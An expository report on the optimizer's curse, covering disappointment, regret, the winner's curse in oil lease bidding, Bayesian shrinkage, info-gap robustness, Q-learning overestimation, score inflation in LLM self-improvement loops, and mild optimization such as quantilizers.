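# The optimizer's curse: why the option a model ranks best does worse than the model says, and what this implies for mild optimization

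## What does it mean for a model's best option to disappoint?

The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect in which the option with the highest estimated value is worth less, on average, than its estimate. It occurs when someone compares several options and each estimate has some error. The analyst need not be biased or hopeful, because choosing the highest estimate causes the effect. It affects firms that rank investment projects and anyone who uses a computer to search a long list of candidates for the best score.

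*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. Its simplest example, which *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) also works through, has three options, each worth exactly zero. The decision maker doesn't know this and relies on an analyst's estimate of each option, which equals the option's true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation one, so an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low and is typically off by about one unit. Statisticians call such estimates unbiased, meaning right on average. The decision maker takes the option with the highest estimate. Over many repetitions that estimate averages 0.85, even though the chosen option is always worth zero.

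The highest estimate is below zero only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. The other seven times, the decision maker picks an option whose estimate is too high. The estimate for any option chosen in advance, such as the second on the list, is right on average. But the decision maker can't know in advance which option will have the highest estimate, because that depends on the errors. Since the three options are equally good, the whole 0.85 comes from selection. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) makes the same point in a more general setting, with equal means as the "null hypothesis" case. The shortfall scales with the errors, so if the estimates typically miss by $10 million, it averages $8.5 million.

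Smith and Winkler define an option's *true value* as the expected value that an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. The *estimate*, or modelled value, is the figure the analyst actually has. In their example, the estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting study, while the true value might cost millions to work out. True value is still an average over possible outcomes, so a drilling site with an excellent true value can turn out dry. The *modelled optimum* is the option with the highest estimate, and *argmax* (short for "the argument of the maximum") is the rule of always choosing it. *Disappointment* is the estimate of the chosen option minus its true value. In symbols, if V_i is the estimate for option i, μ_i its true value and i* the modelled optimum, disappointment under argmax is V_i* − μ_i*.

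A *proxy* is any score that stands in for true value and relates to it imperfectly. The three estimates are unusually well-behaved proxies because their errors are pure noise. An exam mark used as a proxy for competence can have less random errors, for instance when pupils learn how to pass the exam rather than the subject itself.

In this report, "disappointment" means only the amount by which an option's actual value falls short of the model's estimate. *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Bell, 1985) uses the word for the psychological reaction to comparing an outcome with what one had expected. For example, a lottery winner may be much happier with $10,000 if it was the top prize than if it was the lowest.

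### Disappointment, regret and the gap between two rules

Disappointment compares the chosen option with its own estimate. *Regret* compares it with the other options: it is the true value of the best option available minus the true value of the one chosen. In the example regret is zero. The decision maker expected 0.85, got nothing, and still could not have done better, because there was nothing better on the list. (Usage varies. Ben-Haim writes "regret, or disappointment" for the estimate minus the outcome, as if the two words were interchangeable.)

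The statistician Andrew Gelman draws the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), using a decision tree. Chance first puts the decision maker in one of many situations, each offering two options with uncertain payoffs. Choosing the option that looks better in each situation is sensible. The mistake is to value the whole tree by averaging the estimated payoffs of those choices, because the average includes overestimates from every branch. On this view, the curse affects the valuation, not the decision. That seems right as long as the estimates are about equally reliable. If some are much noisier than others, the option with the highest estimate may not be the best bet.

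A third quantity is the difference between the modelled values of the options selected by argmax and by some other rule. It matters to anyone considering the other rule. Suppose the decision maker considers drawing one of the three options at random. A randomly drawn option has an estimate of zero on average, so its modelled value is on average 0.85 lower than that of the argmax option, but its actual value is no lower on average.

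The three options above have equal true values, which Smith and Winkler describe as in a sense the worst possible case. Some readers of Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, objected that this is a corner case and that the curse matters less the more the options really differ. In Smith and Winkler's variant, the true values are −1, 0 and 1 and the errors are as before. Argmax now picks the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction* to the original paper. The other figures below follow from the same normal distributions.

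| Average over many repetitions | True values 0, 0, 0 | True values −1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the option argmax picks | 0.85 | 1.22 |
| True value of that option | 0 | 0.68 |
| Disappointment under argmax | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Regret under argmax | 0 | 0.32 |
| Modelled cost of drawing at random instead | 0.85 | 1.22 |
| True cost of drawing at random instead | 0 | 0.68 |

With spaced options, drawing at random instead of taking the top-ranked option loses a little over half as much value as the model predicts. The random draw produces no disappointment on average, because it doesn't favor options the model overestimates. But its average regret is 1, about three times that of argmax, so someone who cared only about avoiding disappointment would choose at random and do worse on average.

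Disappointment and regret are easy to mix up, and Smith and Winkler may have done so themselves. Their 2006 paper printed 0.22 as the disappointment in the spaced case, while the correction gives 0.54 and attributes the mistake to a simulation error. The difference of 0.32 is exactly the regret, as it would be if the simulation had compared the highest estimate with the true value of the *best* option instead of the *chosen* one. The same pattern appears when the true values are two units apart. Argmax then misses the best option 8% of the time and nearly always loses two units when it does, so the regret is about 0.16, which is also the difference between the printed and corrected figures.

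### From oil leases to decision analysis

The idea came out of the oil business. In 1971 three engineers at Atlantic Richfield (Arco), Capen, Clapp and Campbell, published "Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations", which introduced the "winner's curse". According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their job was to prevent a repeat of a lease sale in which Arco had won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. They argued that the highest bidder for a tract tends to be a company that has overvalued it. A company's estimates may therefore be right on average over all the tracts it bids on and still be too high on the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) gives a formal model in which the argument holds much more generally. In a 1974 note in the *Journal of Finance*, K. C. Brown applied similar reasoning to capital projects inside a firm,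 where managers drop the projects with low estimates, so the forecasts for the projects they adopt look over-optimistic afterwards. Harrison and March (1984) called the outcome minus the estimate "postdecision surprise", a term Smith and Winkler later adopted. Gelman, with Rogard and Lu, published an overlapping analysis in 2007 without knowing of Smith and Winkler's.

In the auction version, a company's rivals select it as the winner by bidding less, so it can be disappointed even if it looked at only one tract and never chose among options as a single decision maker does. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) explains this with drilling rights that are worth the same to every bidder. Each company gets an unbiased estimate from its experts, but the estimates vary widely. Companies with high estimates tend to bid high, so the winner is likely to be a company whose experts were too optimistic.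 Thaler cites Capen and colleagues, who suggest that a bidder pleased at beating two or three competitors should be less pleased at beating 50.

Thaler reports a classroom experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson that shows how strong this effect can be. They auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students in 48 sealed-bid auctions. The students' estimates of a jar's value averaged $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying. But the winning bids averaged $10.01, so the average winner lost about two dollars.

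Thaler distinguishes two forms of the winner's curse. In the first, the winning bid exceeds the value of the tract and the company loses money. In the second, milder form, the tract is worth less than the company's experts estimated, but the company may still make a profit. Only the second has a direct counterpart for a single decision maker, and it is the same quantity as disappointment. The first depends on the price, which a bidder can partly control. A company that understands the problem can work out what a tract is worth *given that it wins*, and bid less. A single decision maker has no rivals to allow for and can see every estimate, so is better placed than a bidder to judge how much selection has inflated the highest one.

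Studies of actual lease sales show why it helps to distinguish the two kinds of curse. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen examined 1,223 leases sold in the Gulf of Mexico from 1954 to 1969 and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value, with 62% of the leases dry. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau studied the same sales with a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, and concluded that the companies had made money. But they also found that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by scaling all their bids down. The two analyses therefore disagree about the first kind of curse, whether the winners lost money, but both are consistent with companies overvaluing the leases they won. The bids are not conclusive evidence of overvaluation, though, because a company can also bid too much when it misjudges its competitors.

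### Choosing less hard

If the options a model overestimates tend to collect at the top of its ranking, one response is to avoid the very top. *Mild optimization* covers any rule that deliberately stops short of the option the model ranks best. One such rule, from AI safety research, is the *quantilizer*. It starts with a *base distribution*, the options that would come up without any selection by score, such as the things people ordinarily do, and draws at random from the best-scoring fraction q of them. If q is one tenth, it draws from the top tenth.

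Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, points out that anyone who accepts an option because its estimate clears a positive threshold will also overvalue it on average, even without comparing it to other options, because the threshold favors options whose value was overestimated. If every option is worth zero, with the same errors as before, and we accept any whose estimate exceeds 1, the accepted estimates average about 1.5. That is higher than the average estimate when argmax chooses among three options.

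A mild rule can reduce the amount of disappointment. Imagine 1,000 options, all truly worth zero, again with errors of standard deviation one. The highest estimate averages about 3.2, while a quantilizer that picks at random from the top tenth gets an option with an average estimate of about 1.75. By the model's estimates, the quantilizer gives up roughly 1.5 units, but it actually gives up nothing because all the options are worth the same.

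This follows from an identity that holds for any pair of rules. The modelled loss from using a mild rule instead of argmax, minus the true loss, equals the disappointment under argmax minus the disappointment under the mild rule. The model therefore overstates the loss whenever argmax disappoints more, which is not guaranteed. Argmax does disappoint more in the toy cases, but their errors are independent, unbiased and all the same size. Errors in forecasts for a factory, or in the scores a program gives to a language model's answers, may lack some or all of these properties. For such cases, we need evidence on whether a model that overestimates its best option also overstates the loss from passing it over, and by how much.

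## How large is the overstatement, and what changes it?

If the estimates are unbiased, the average disappointment from taking the highest one can't be negative. Ben-Haim proves this in three steps. As before, V_i is the estimate for option i, μ_i is its true value and i* is the option with the highest estimate. Let b be the option with the highest true value.

1. V_i* − μ_i* ≥ V_i* − μ_b, because no option is worth more than b.
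2. V_i* − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b, because no option has a higher estimate than i*.
3. V_b − μ_b averages zero, because the estimate for b is unbiased.

So disappointment is always at least as large as the error in the estimate for the truly best option, and that error averages zero.

The argument uses unbiasedness only in the third step, and only for option b. The estimates for the other options can be biased in either direction, and the errors need not be independent, normal or equal in size. The third step works for b because the true values alone determine which option is b. It would fail for i*, because the errors help determine which option is i*. The result doesn't apply if an analyst undervalues the best option by $2 million on average, since average disappointment then only has to exceed −$2 million.

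The first of the two inequalities leaves out μ_b − μ_i*, which is regret, and the second leaves out V_i* − V_b, the margin by which the winning estimate beats the estimate for the best option. With unbiased estimates, average disappointment is the sum of the averages of these two terms. In the earlier example with options worth −1, 0 and 1, it is 0.32 + 0.22 = 0.54. Because the margin is never negative, average regret can't exceed average disappointment. A firm can therefore put an upper limit on its average regret by comparing forecasts with outcomes, even though it rarely learns what the rejected projects would have earned.

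### More options, and options further apart

When all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, the size of the disappointment depends only on the number of options and the standard deviation of the errors. Smith and Winkler put it at 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

The growth soon slows. The chance that all n estimates fall below some level is the chance for one estimate raised to the power n, and very high values are so rare under a bell curve that each further option adds little. Going from ten options to 1,000 only about doubles the disappointment, to 3.2 standard deviations. (Heavy-tailed errors, which produce extreme values far more often, can make it grow much faster.)

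The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction changed every figure except the one for equal options. In this table, three options have evenly spaced true values, and the spacing is in standard deviations of the error.

| Spacing of true values | Chance that argmax picks the best option | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Disappointment as corrected in 2007 |
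|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Ben-Haim's lecture notes for the Technion, dated December 2019, still reproduce the original page with the old figures. The disappointment falls to half of its maximum when the options' true values are about 1.3 standard deviations apart, and to about a quarter when they are two standard deviations apart. A reader of those notes would conclude that the curse has nearly disappeared at two standard deviations.

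### Shared errors and unequal errors

Forecasts for competing options often share inputs. Smith and Winkler mention alternative plans for developing an oil field, which may all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is, but the error has little effect on which plan ranks first.

In their example, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate overstates the value by half of the fixed amount on average. If the errors always go the same way, both estimates are too high half of the time and too low the other half, so the average overstatement is zero. If they always go opposite ways, one estimate is always too high, and the overstatement is the full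 amount. For normal errors and equally good options, a correlation of ρ between every pair of errors multiplies the average overstatement by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

A shared error can still do damage if it isn't zero on average. A company that assumes too high an oil price will overvalue all its projects, including any it picks at random. But if the assumption inflates every estimate by the same amount, it doesn't affect the comparison between argmax and a milder rule, because it adds equally to the overstatement under both.

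Correlation has the opposite effect when several judges score the same option. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models a leaderboard of 20 equally good language models, ranked by the average score from a jury. Each judge's scores include random noise and a bias for or against particular models. With one judge, the winner's score is too high by 2.09 units. Ten judges with unrelated biases reduce this to 0.66, but ten judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce it only to 1.07. No number of such judges could bring it below 0.89, because averaging removes the noise but not the biases the judges share.

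When some estimates are noisier than others, the noisiest rank first too often. Arbuzov simulates ten bidders for an item worth the same to all of them. The standard deviations of their errors range from 0.2 to 1.1. The most precise bidder wins 0.85% of the auctions and the noisiest wins 20.5%. A bidder who knew the exact value would win only if the other nine all guessed too low, which happens one time in 512. The same arithmetic applies to a firm choosing among ten equally good projects, some harder to forecast than others.

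School rankings show the same pattern. Arbuzov cites Howard Wainer's finding that six of the 50 top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania were among the smallest 3% of schools in the state, four times as many as expected from their share of schools. A small school's average depends on few pupils, so chance affects it more, and small schools are also overrepresented at the bottom of such rankings. When some estimates are this much noisier than others, a Bayesian correction can change the ranking because it discounts the noisier estimates more.

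### How much of a high estimate is real

The fixed true values in these examples are convenient, but a decision maker doesn't know them. The standard alternative treats the true values as draws from a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ_V². (The subscript stands for "value" and has nothing to do with the estimates V_i.) Each estimate is the true value plus an independent normal error with mean zero and variance σ_X². The variance of the estimates is then σ_V² + σ_X², and the share of it that comes from real differences is the *reliability*:

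r = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

The best straight-line prediction of true value from an estimate has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the estimates. Since the error is unrelated to the true value, the covariance is just σ_V², so the slope is r. With normal distributions no curved prediction does better, and the expected true value given an estimate is exactly

E[μ_i | V_i] = m + r(V_i − m).

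In words, measured from the mean, the expected true value is r times the estimate.

Suppose a firm is choosing among ten projects. The true values of such projects average $50 million with a standard deviation of $6 million, and the errors in the firm's estimates have a standard deviation of $8 million. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(36 + 64) = $10 million, and r is 36/100, or 0.36. The highest of ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, at $65.4 million. But only 36% of that $15.4 million lead reflects higher true value, so the project's expected true value is about $55.5 million and the average disappointment is $9.9 million. Halving the standard deviation of the errors to $4 million would raise r to 0.69 and cut the average disappointment to $3.4 million.

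With N options, the average disappointment is (1 − r) × √(σ_V² + σ_X²) × m_N, where m_N is the average maximum of N standard normal draws (0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten). When r is zero, this is the formula for equally good options.

For any milder rule that uses only the estimates, the true loss is also r times the modelled loss. If the firm picked a project at random, for example, the modelled loss would be $15.4 million and the true loss would be $5.5 million, again 36%. The true loss is smaller than the model predicts, but it never becomes a gain, because a higher estimate still means a higher expected true value. These results depend on the errors being normal, equally large for every option and unrelated to true value.

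### Decisions on a continuous scale

Many decisions are choices from a range instead of a list. A retailer, for example, can order any quantity of stock, and usually chooses the one that would have cost least on average over past days. Operations researchers call this method *sample average approximation*. The past average for any one quantity is an unbiased estimate of its expected cost, but the lowest past average tends to be too low. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (Dentcheva and Lin, 2021) shows this with one inequality. On any set of data, the minimum cost is no higher than the cost of the truly best decision, and the cost of that decision is right on average. This is the same three-step proof, applied to costs instead of values and to infinitely many options.

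A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose someone must guess an uncertain quantity with variance 1, and the penalty is the squared error. The best guess is the true mean, which has an average penalty of 1. With ten observations, the guess that minimizes the average past penalty is the sample mean. Its penalty averages 0.9 on those observations but 1.1 on new ones. Half of the 0.2 gap is regret from missing the true mean, and the other half comes from scoring the guess on the data that produced it.

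*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) derives the bias for a broad class of such problems. To a first approximation, the bias is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. It tends to be large when the decision has many adjustable parameters, because a single observation can then move the decision a long way and is also used to score it. In the squared-distance example, the gap is 2/n for one number and 2d/n for d unrelated numbers. Constraints lower the bias because they limit the directions in which the data can move the decision.

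For a list of equally good options, the disappointment shrinks in proportion to the standard error, so four times as much data halves it. The same increase removes three quarters of it when the cost curve is smooth and has a single clear minimum. The difference comes from correlated errors. On such a curve, only the close neighbors of the best decision are nearly as good, and nearly the same errors affect them all. Iyengar and colleagues' result needs that curvature, so it doesn't directly cover linear problems, which have none. Even where the bias shrinks, Dentcheva and Lin found in numerical experiments that it often shrank slowly and could still matter in large samples.

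Overoptimistic results can be common even when the average bias is small. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that their probability doesn't go to zero as the sample grows. In the squared-distance example with 1,000 observations, the average gap is only 0.002, but the reported penalty is too low slightly more than half the time.

### Selecting again and again

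Some procedures select repeatedly and build each choice on earlier estimates. An early example is Q-learning, a 1989 method for training a program to act by trial and error. The program estimates the future reward from each action in each situation. After acting, it moves that action's estimate towards the reward it just received plus the *highest* estimate, slightly discounted, among the actions available next. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) describes the result as estimating the expected maximum instead of the maximum expected value, a problem that goes back to Clark's 1961 work on order statistics. Thrun and Schwartz described the resulting bias in Q-learning in 1993.

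Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, identify this "maximization bias" with the optimizer's curse and explain how it spreads. An inflated estimate for one situation becomes part of the target for the situations that lead to it, which inflates their estimates in turn. Suppose every reward is zero, each situation offers three actions and the estimates always have independent errors of standard deviation one. Selecting the highest estimate once overstates the value by 0.85 on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, the inflation builds up as it is passed back, until the average estimate is 7.65 too high.

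In 2010 Hado van Hasselt proposed keeping two independent sets of estimates, one to choose the action and the other to value it. With options worth −1, 0 and 1 again, the option with the highest estimate in the first set is worth 0.68 on average. The second set's estimate of it also averages 0.68, so it is unbiased for the chosen option. But it underestimates the best option, which is worth 1, by the average regret of 0.32. The highest estimate in a single set averages 1.22, which is too high. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) cites van Hasselt's proof that the double method tends to underestimate slightly, and *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) proposes an estimator that lies between the two.

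The remedy requires the errors in the two sets of estimates to be independent. Double DQN, a popular version for neural networks, uses an older copy of the same network for its second set, so the errors are still correlated and some overestimation remains. Nagarajan and colleagues instead trained two sets of estimates on different samples of experience. Across 57 Atari games, their method overestimated less than Double DQN and scored higher on 47.

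Language models that improve themselves go through a similar cycle. In a typical loop, a model proposes changes to its own instructions, tests them on a small set of tasks and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current version. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran such loops with openly available Qwen language models. In each round the model wrote four new versions of its instructions. Hu and Tang used 600 test items that played no part in the selection to measure how good the versions really were.

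Hu and Tang describe a single round with the breeder's equation, R = h²S. In animal breeding, S is how far the selected parents exceed the herd's average, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h² is the heritable share of the variation. In the loop, S is the best candidate's measured lead over the average candidate in its round, R is its true lead, and h² is the reliability r. The overstatement, S − R, is then (1 − h²) times the spread of the measured scores times 1.03, the average maximum of four standard normal draws, as it was for the firm's projects. Luck in the current version's score affects all four comparisons equally, so it cancels when the candidates are compared with each other.

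The equation fitted well when Hu and Tang tested it on candidates from their own runs. Across nine settings and test sets of 8 to 256 items, the predicted ratio of true to measured lead was off by 0.064 on average. The error fell to 0.034 when they replaced the normal distribution of true effects with the observed one, which had heavier tails. With test sets of 16 items, the true lead was 1% to 51% of the measured one.

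Keeping only apparent improvements adds a further bias, like the one Marks found for options that clear a threshold. Suppose a single candidate is worse than the current version by e, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e. The measured change is right on average, but the loop accepts the candidate only if the error exceeds e. This happens about 16% of the time, and the average error in those cases is 1.53e, so an accepted candidate seems better by about half of e when it is actually worse by e. Most proposals were in fact harmful. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the one they would replace.

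After accounting for which changes were accepted, Hu and Tang's model predicted that the gains from changes kept in the first round would be overstated by an average of 9.0 percentage points of accuracy with 16 items. The actual average was 9.1. The predictions were much less accurate for individual settings, each of which had only a handful of accepted changes. In one setting, the overstatement was 12.9 points, compared with a predicted 7.0.

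The overstatement in later rounds is harder to predict because the loop reuses the same test items. The current version was selected partly through luck on those items, and a new version has to beat that lucky score. With 16 items, changes accepted against such a version overstated their gains by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 predicted by the model for fresh items. The overstatements still added up, and in a preregistered study the final scores of these loops exceeded the accuracy on unused items by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

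True accuracy sometimes improved even when the score was inflated. On a question-sorting task, the smallest Qwen model's true accuracy rose by 13.7 points with 16 items and by 24.2 with 256. But when a newer model started from instructions that were already good, the reported gains from loops with 16 items were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while true accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

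Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain, for the same reason that van Hasselt's second set of estimates does. Individual results were still typically off by about 6 points. Stricter rules for keeping changes didn't help. Accepting a change only if it also scored better on a second half of the test items left true accuracy 1.6 points lower on average than keeping whatever scored best, though this difference could be due to chance. Requiring a change to pass a conventional significance test was clearly worse on the question-sorting task, where it lost 7.4 points of real improvement with the smallest model and 12.3 with a larger one.

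## Can the estimates be corrected before the choice is made?

Smith and Winkler proposed correcting every estimate before ranking the options. Before the options are analysed, the decision maker writes down a *prior*, a probability distribution for what options of this kind are worth, and describes how large the errors in the estimates tend to be. Bayes' rule combines this information with the estimates to give each option a *posterior mean*, its expected true value given the estimates. The decision maker then takes the option with the highest posterior mean.

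With normal distributions and independent options, this is the formula from the previous section, except that each option now has its own reliability:

v̂_i = m + r_i(V_i − m), where r_i = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_i²).

Here v̂_i is the posterior mean and σ_i² is the variance of the error in option i's estimate. Pulling an estimate towards the prior mean is called *shrinkage*.

The firm's projects are worth $50 million on average, with a standard deviation of $6 million. The firm has studied project A carefully and project B in a hurry.

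| $ million | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 60 | 66 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 3 | 8 |
| Reliability | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Posterior mean | 58.0 | 55.8 |

Choosing the option with the highest raw estimate selects B, which has an estimate of 66 but a true value of 55.8 on average. The corrected ranking puts A first with an estimate of 58, which matches its true value on average. B would rank first after correction only if its raw estimate were above 72.2.

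If the errors are equally large for every option, shrinkage can't change the order, because it multiplies every option's distance from the mean by the same r. The firm that chose among ten equally noisy projects would still choose the one estimated at $65.4 million, but would expect it to be worth $55.5 million. If the project costs $60 million, it looks worth doing on the raw estimate but not on the corrected one.

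### Why selection does no harm to a posterior mean

Replacing each estimate with its posterior mean removes the disappointment on average. Given the full set of estimates, each option's expected true value is its posterior mean. The choice depends only on the estimates, so once they are known, the chosen option is known too, and its expected true value is still its posterior mean. The average disappointment is therefore zero for every possible set of estimates, and so zero overall.

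The original estimates were unbiased in a different sense, because they were right on average for a fixed true value. But the decision maker knows the estimates and not the true values. Smith and Winkler call the difference a matter of "proper conditioning", in a passage that a reader quotes in a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The proof also covers a decision maker who chooses the second-best option or draws at random from the top tenth. Neither rule produces disappointment on average. If the posterior means are correct, a mild rule therefore loses as much value on average as the model predicts, by the identity in the first section. The case for quantilizing then has to rest on errors that the correction misses.

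Many people find it odd that selection should make no difference. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, illustrates the point, which the statistician Philip Dawid raised in 1994, with a simulated screen of ten drugs per run. The drugs' true effects have variance 1 and their measurement errors have variance 4, so the reliability is 0.2. In 500 runs Senn drew one drug at random, and in another 500 he took the drug with the highest measured effect. The slope of true effect on measured effect was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher measured effects, but a drug with a given measured effect had the same true effect on average however it was picked.

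According to Senn, the prior already describes the whole population of drugs. Each drug is implicitly compared with all of them, so nine more from the same population don't change its corrected estimate. This is also why the formula doesn't include the number of options, even though the curse gets worse as the list grows. A longer list produces a higher top estimate, and shrinkage takes more off a higher estimate.

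Correcting each estimate separately gives the wrong answer if the options have something unknown in common. In Senn's second model, the drugs belong to one chemical class whose average quality is uncertain, so the other drugs' results are also evidence about the winner. Suppose one drug measures 3, four others average 1, the prior mean is 0 and the errors have half the variance of the true effects. Corrected separately, the top drug's estimate is 2. Senn's formula gives 1.27 if all drugs in a class are equally good, and 2.08 if four fifths of the variation in true effects lies within classes. An analyst who has tested only one class must rely on the prior for much of the split between variation within classes and variation between them, a dependence that Senn calls "disturbing".

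### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim objects to Smith and Winkler's remedy by asking where the decision maker would get these distributions. One answer is to estimate the prior from the options themselves. An analyst who knows the variance of the errors can subtract it from the variance of the estimates to get the variance of the true values. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, use a version of this method, called *empirical Bayes*, to shrink the estimate for each treatment in an experiment towards the average for all the treatments.

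A puzzle from the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* is a good test of whether the estimates can be corrected. Ten boxes contain gold coins. The first is correctly labeled 50. Each of the other nine labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, an error with a variance of 66.5. Those labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, so argmax picks the box labeled 60.

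The nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5, barely more than the errors alone would produce. That leaves a variance of about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so the reliability is 0.07. The estimate for the box marked 60 shrinks to 49.4, so the box marked 50 wins. This was the right choice, because the commenter had put 45 coins in each of the other nine. But if the nine labels had been only about 3% more spread out, the box marked 60 would still have ranked first. Berman and colleagues warn that the estimated spread of true values is unreliable when there are few options, and that shrinking towards the group average can undervalue an option that really is far better than the rest.

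A *hierarchical* model goes further by treating the prior's mean and spread as unknowns with their own distributions. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman notes that his 2007 paper on decision trees and Smith and Winkler's paper both take this approach. The 2007 paper also tried a *parametric bootstrap*, which simulates new data from the fitted model, repeats the choices on those data, and measures how far the estimated values of the chosen options exceed their known values in the model. The analyst then subtracts that amount from the original valuation.

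Hierarchical models can also shrink the estimates for exceptional options less severely. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), which deals with large numbers of online experiments, gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor in addition to a common one. The resulting prior has heavier tails than a normal curve, so an effect far outside the usual range can keep more of its estimated size. Whether it should depends on how common real outliers are, and a mistake about that does the most damage at the top of a ranking.

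The proof of zero disappointment averages over the decision maker's own prior, so it offers no protection if that prior is wrong. Suppose the firm's projects are all worth exactly $50 million, but the firm believes that their true values have a standard deviation of $6 million. If its estimation errors have a standard deviation of $8 million, it applies a reliability of 0.36 when the right figure is zero. The corrected estimate of the best project is then too high by an average of $4.4 million with ten projects and $7.2 million with 100, so the length of the list matters again. The imperfect correction still removes 64% of the overstatement. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) makes the general point that noisy estimates need shrinking, but that too little shrinkage leaves effects systematically overestimated, and they then fail to replicate.

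These questions divide people who evaluate charities. Some programs, such as distributing malaria nets, have been tested in many trials. Estimates for others, such as reducing the risk of human extinction, rest on long chains of guesses and are often far higher. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell argued against taking such estimates literally. He thought that they needed a Bayesian adjustment, that people rarely made it large enough, and that an explicit formula was seldom adequate.

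The arithmetic shows how much is at stake. Imagine equal numbers of well-studied and speculative programs, with the same distribution of true values but reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Measured from the prior mean, the best speculative estimate is on average *twice* the best well-studied one. The program behind it is on average worth *half* as much. (The top estimate in a group is proportional to 1/√r and the true value behind it to √r.)

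Defenders of speculative programs can reply that the true values of these programs also vary far more than those of other programs. If the spread of true values is larger in the same proportion as the spread of errors, the estimates are equally reliable and speculative programs deserve no extra discount. The mathematics seems right, but nobody observes how spread out the true values are. GiveWell has not adopted a general correction and instead discounts for particular weaknesses in the evidence. It multiplies the estimated income gain from deworming children by 0.13, largely because the evidence for that gain comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. Adding a full correction for the optimizer's curse would partly count the same doubt twice.

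### Choosing without a prior

Ben-Haim's own proposal is for people who refuse to supply a prior. It comes from *info-gap theory*, a method for decisions in which the probabilities are unknown. The decision maker names a value that would be good enough and picks the option that can tolerate the largest error and still reach it. For a single option, this robustness is

(estimate − required value) / error scale,

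or zero if the estimate falls short of the requirement. An option therefore has no robustness at all against missing its own estimate. To gain any, the decision maker must settle for less than the model promises.

Suppose the firm requires $55 million. Project A's robustness is (60 − 55)/3 = 1.67 and project B's is (66 − 55)/8 = 1.38, so the firm picks A, as it would by comparing posterior means. If it requires $58 million, A's robustness is 0.67 and B's is 1.0, so it picks B. The preference reverses at $56.4 million. Ben-Haim regards such reversals as a normal feature of the method, since a more ambitious target may justify a bigger gamble.

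Under some conditions, the most robust option is also the one most likely to meet the requirement. Ben-Haim shows that this holds, for instance, if the true values are normally distributed around the estimates and the error scales are proportional to the standard deviations, even if the decision maker doesn't know those standard deviations. But the first condition assumes there is no optimizer's curse. If the firm's prior is right, true values are not centered on the estimates, and high estimates tend to be too high. A then has a 50% chance of reaching $58 million and B only 32%, although B is the more robust choice. Info-gap improves on argmax by penalizing noisy estimates, but without a prior it can't allow for the fact that a high, noisy estimate is probably an overestimate.

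### Correcting the winner's estimate

Frequentists also use no prior. They judge a method by how often it would be right in repeated samples, and most of their tools correct what the analyst reports about the chosen option without changing which option is chosen.

The simplest correction is to choose on one half of the data and evaluate the choice on the other, which removes the bias just as van Hasselt's second set of estimates does. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that the bias may remain when each half trains a predictive model and the models are wrong. Splitting the data also makes the choice worse, because halving the data multiplies the standard errors by 1.41. With three options spaced one full-data standard error apart, the chance of picking the best one falls from 73% to about 63%. *Cross-fitting* recovers some of the lost precision by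 swapping the two halves and averaging the results.

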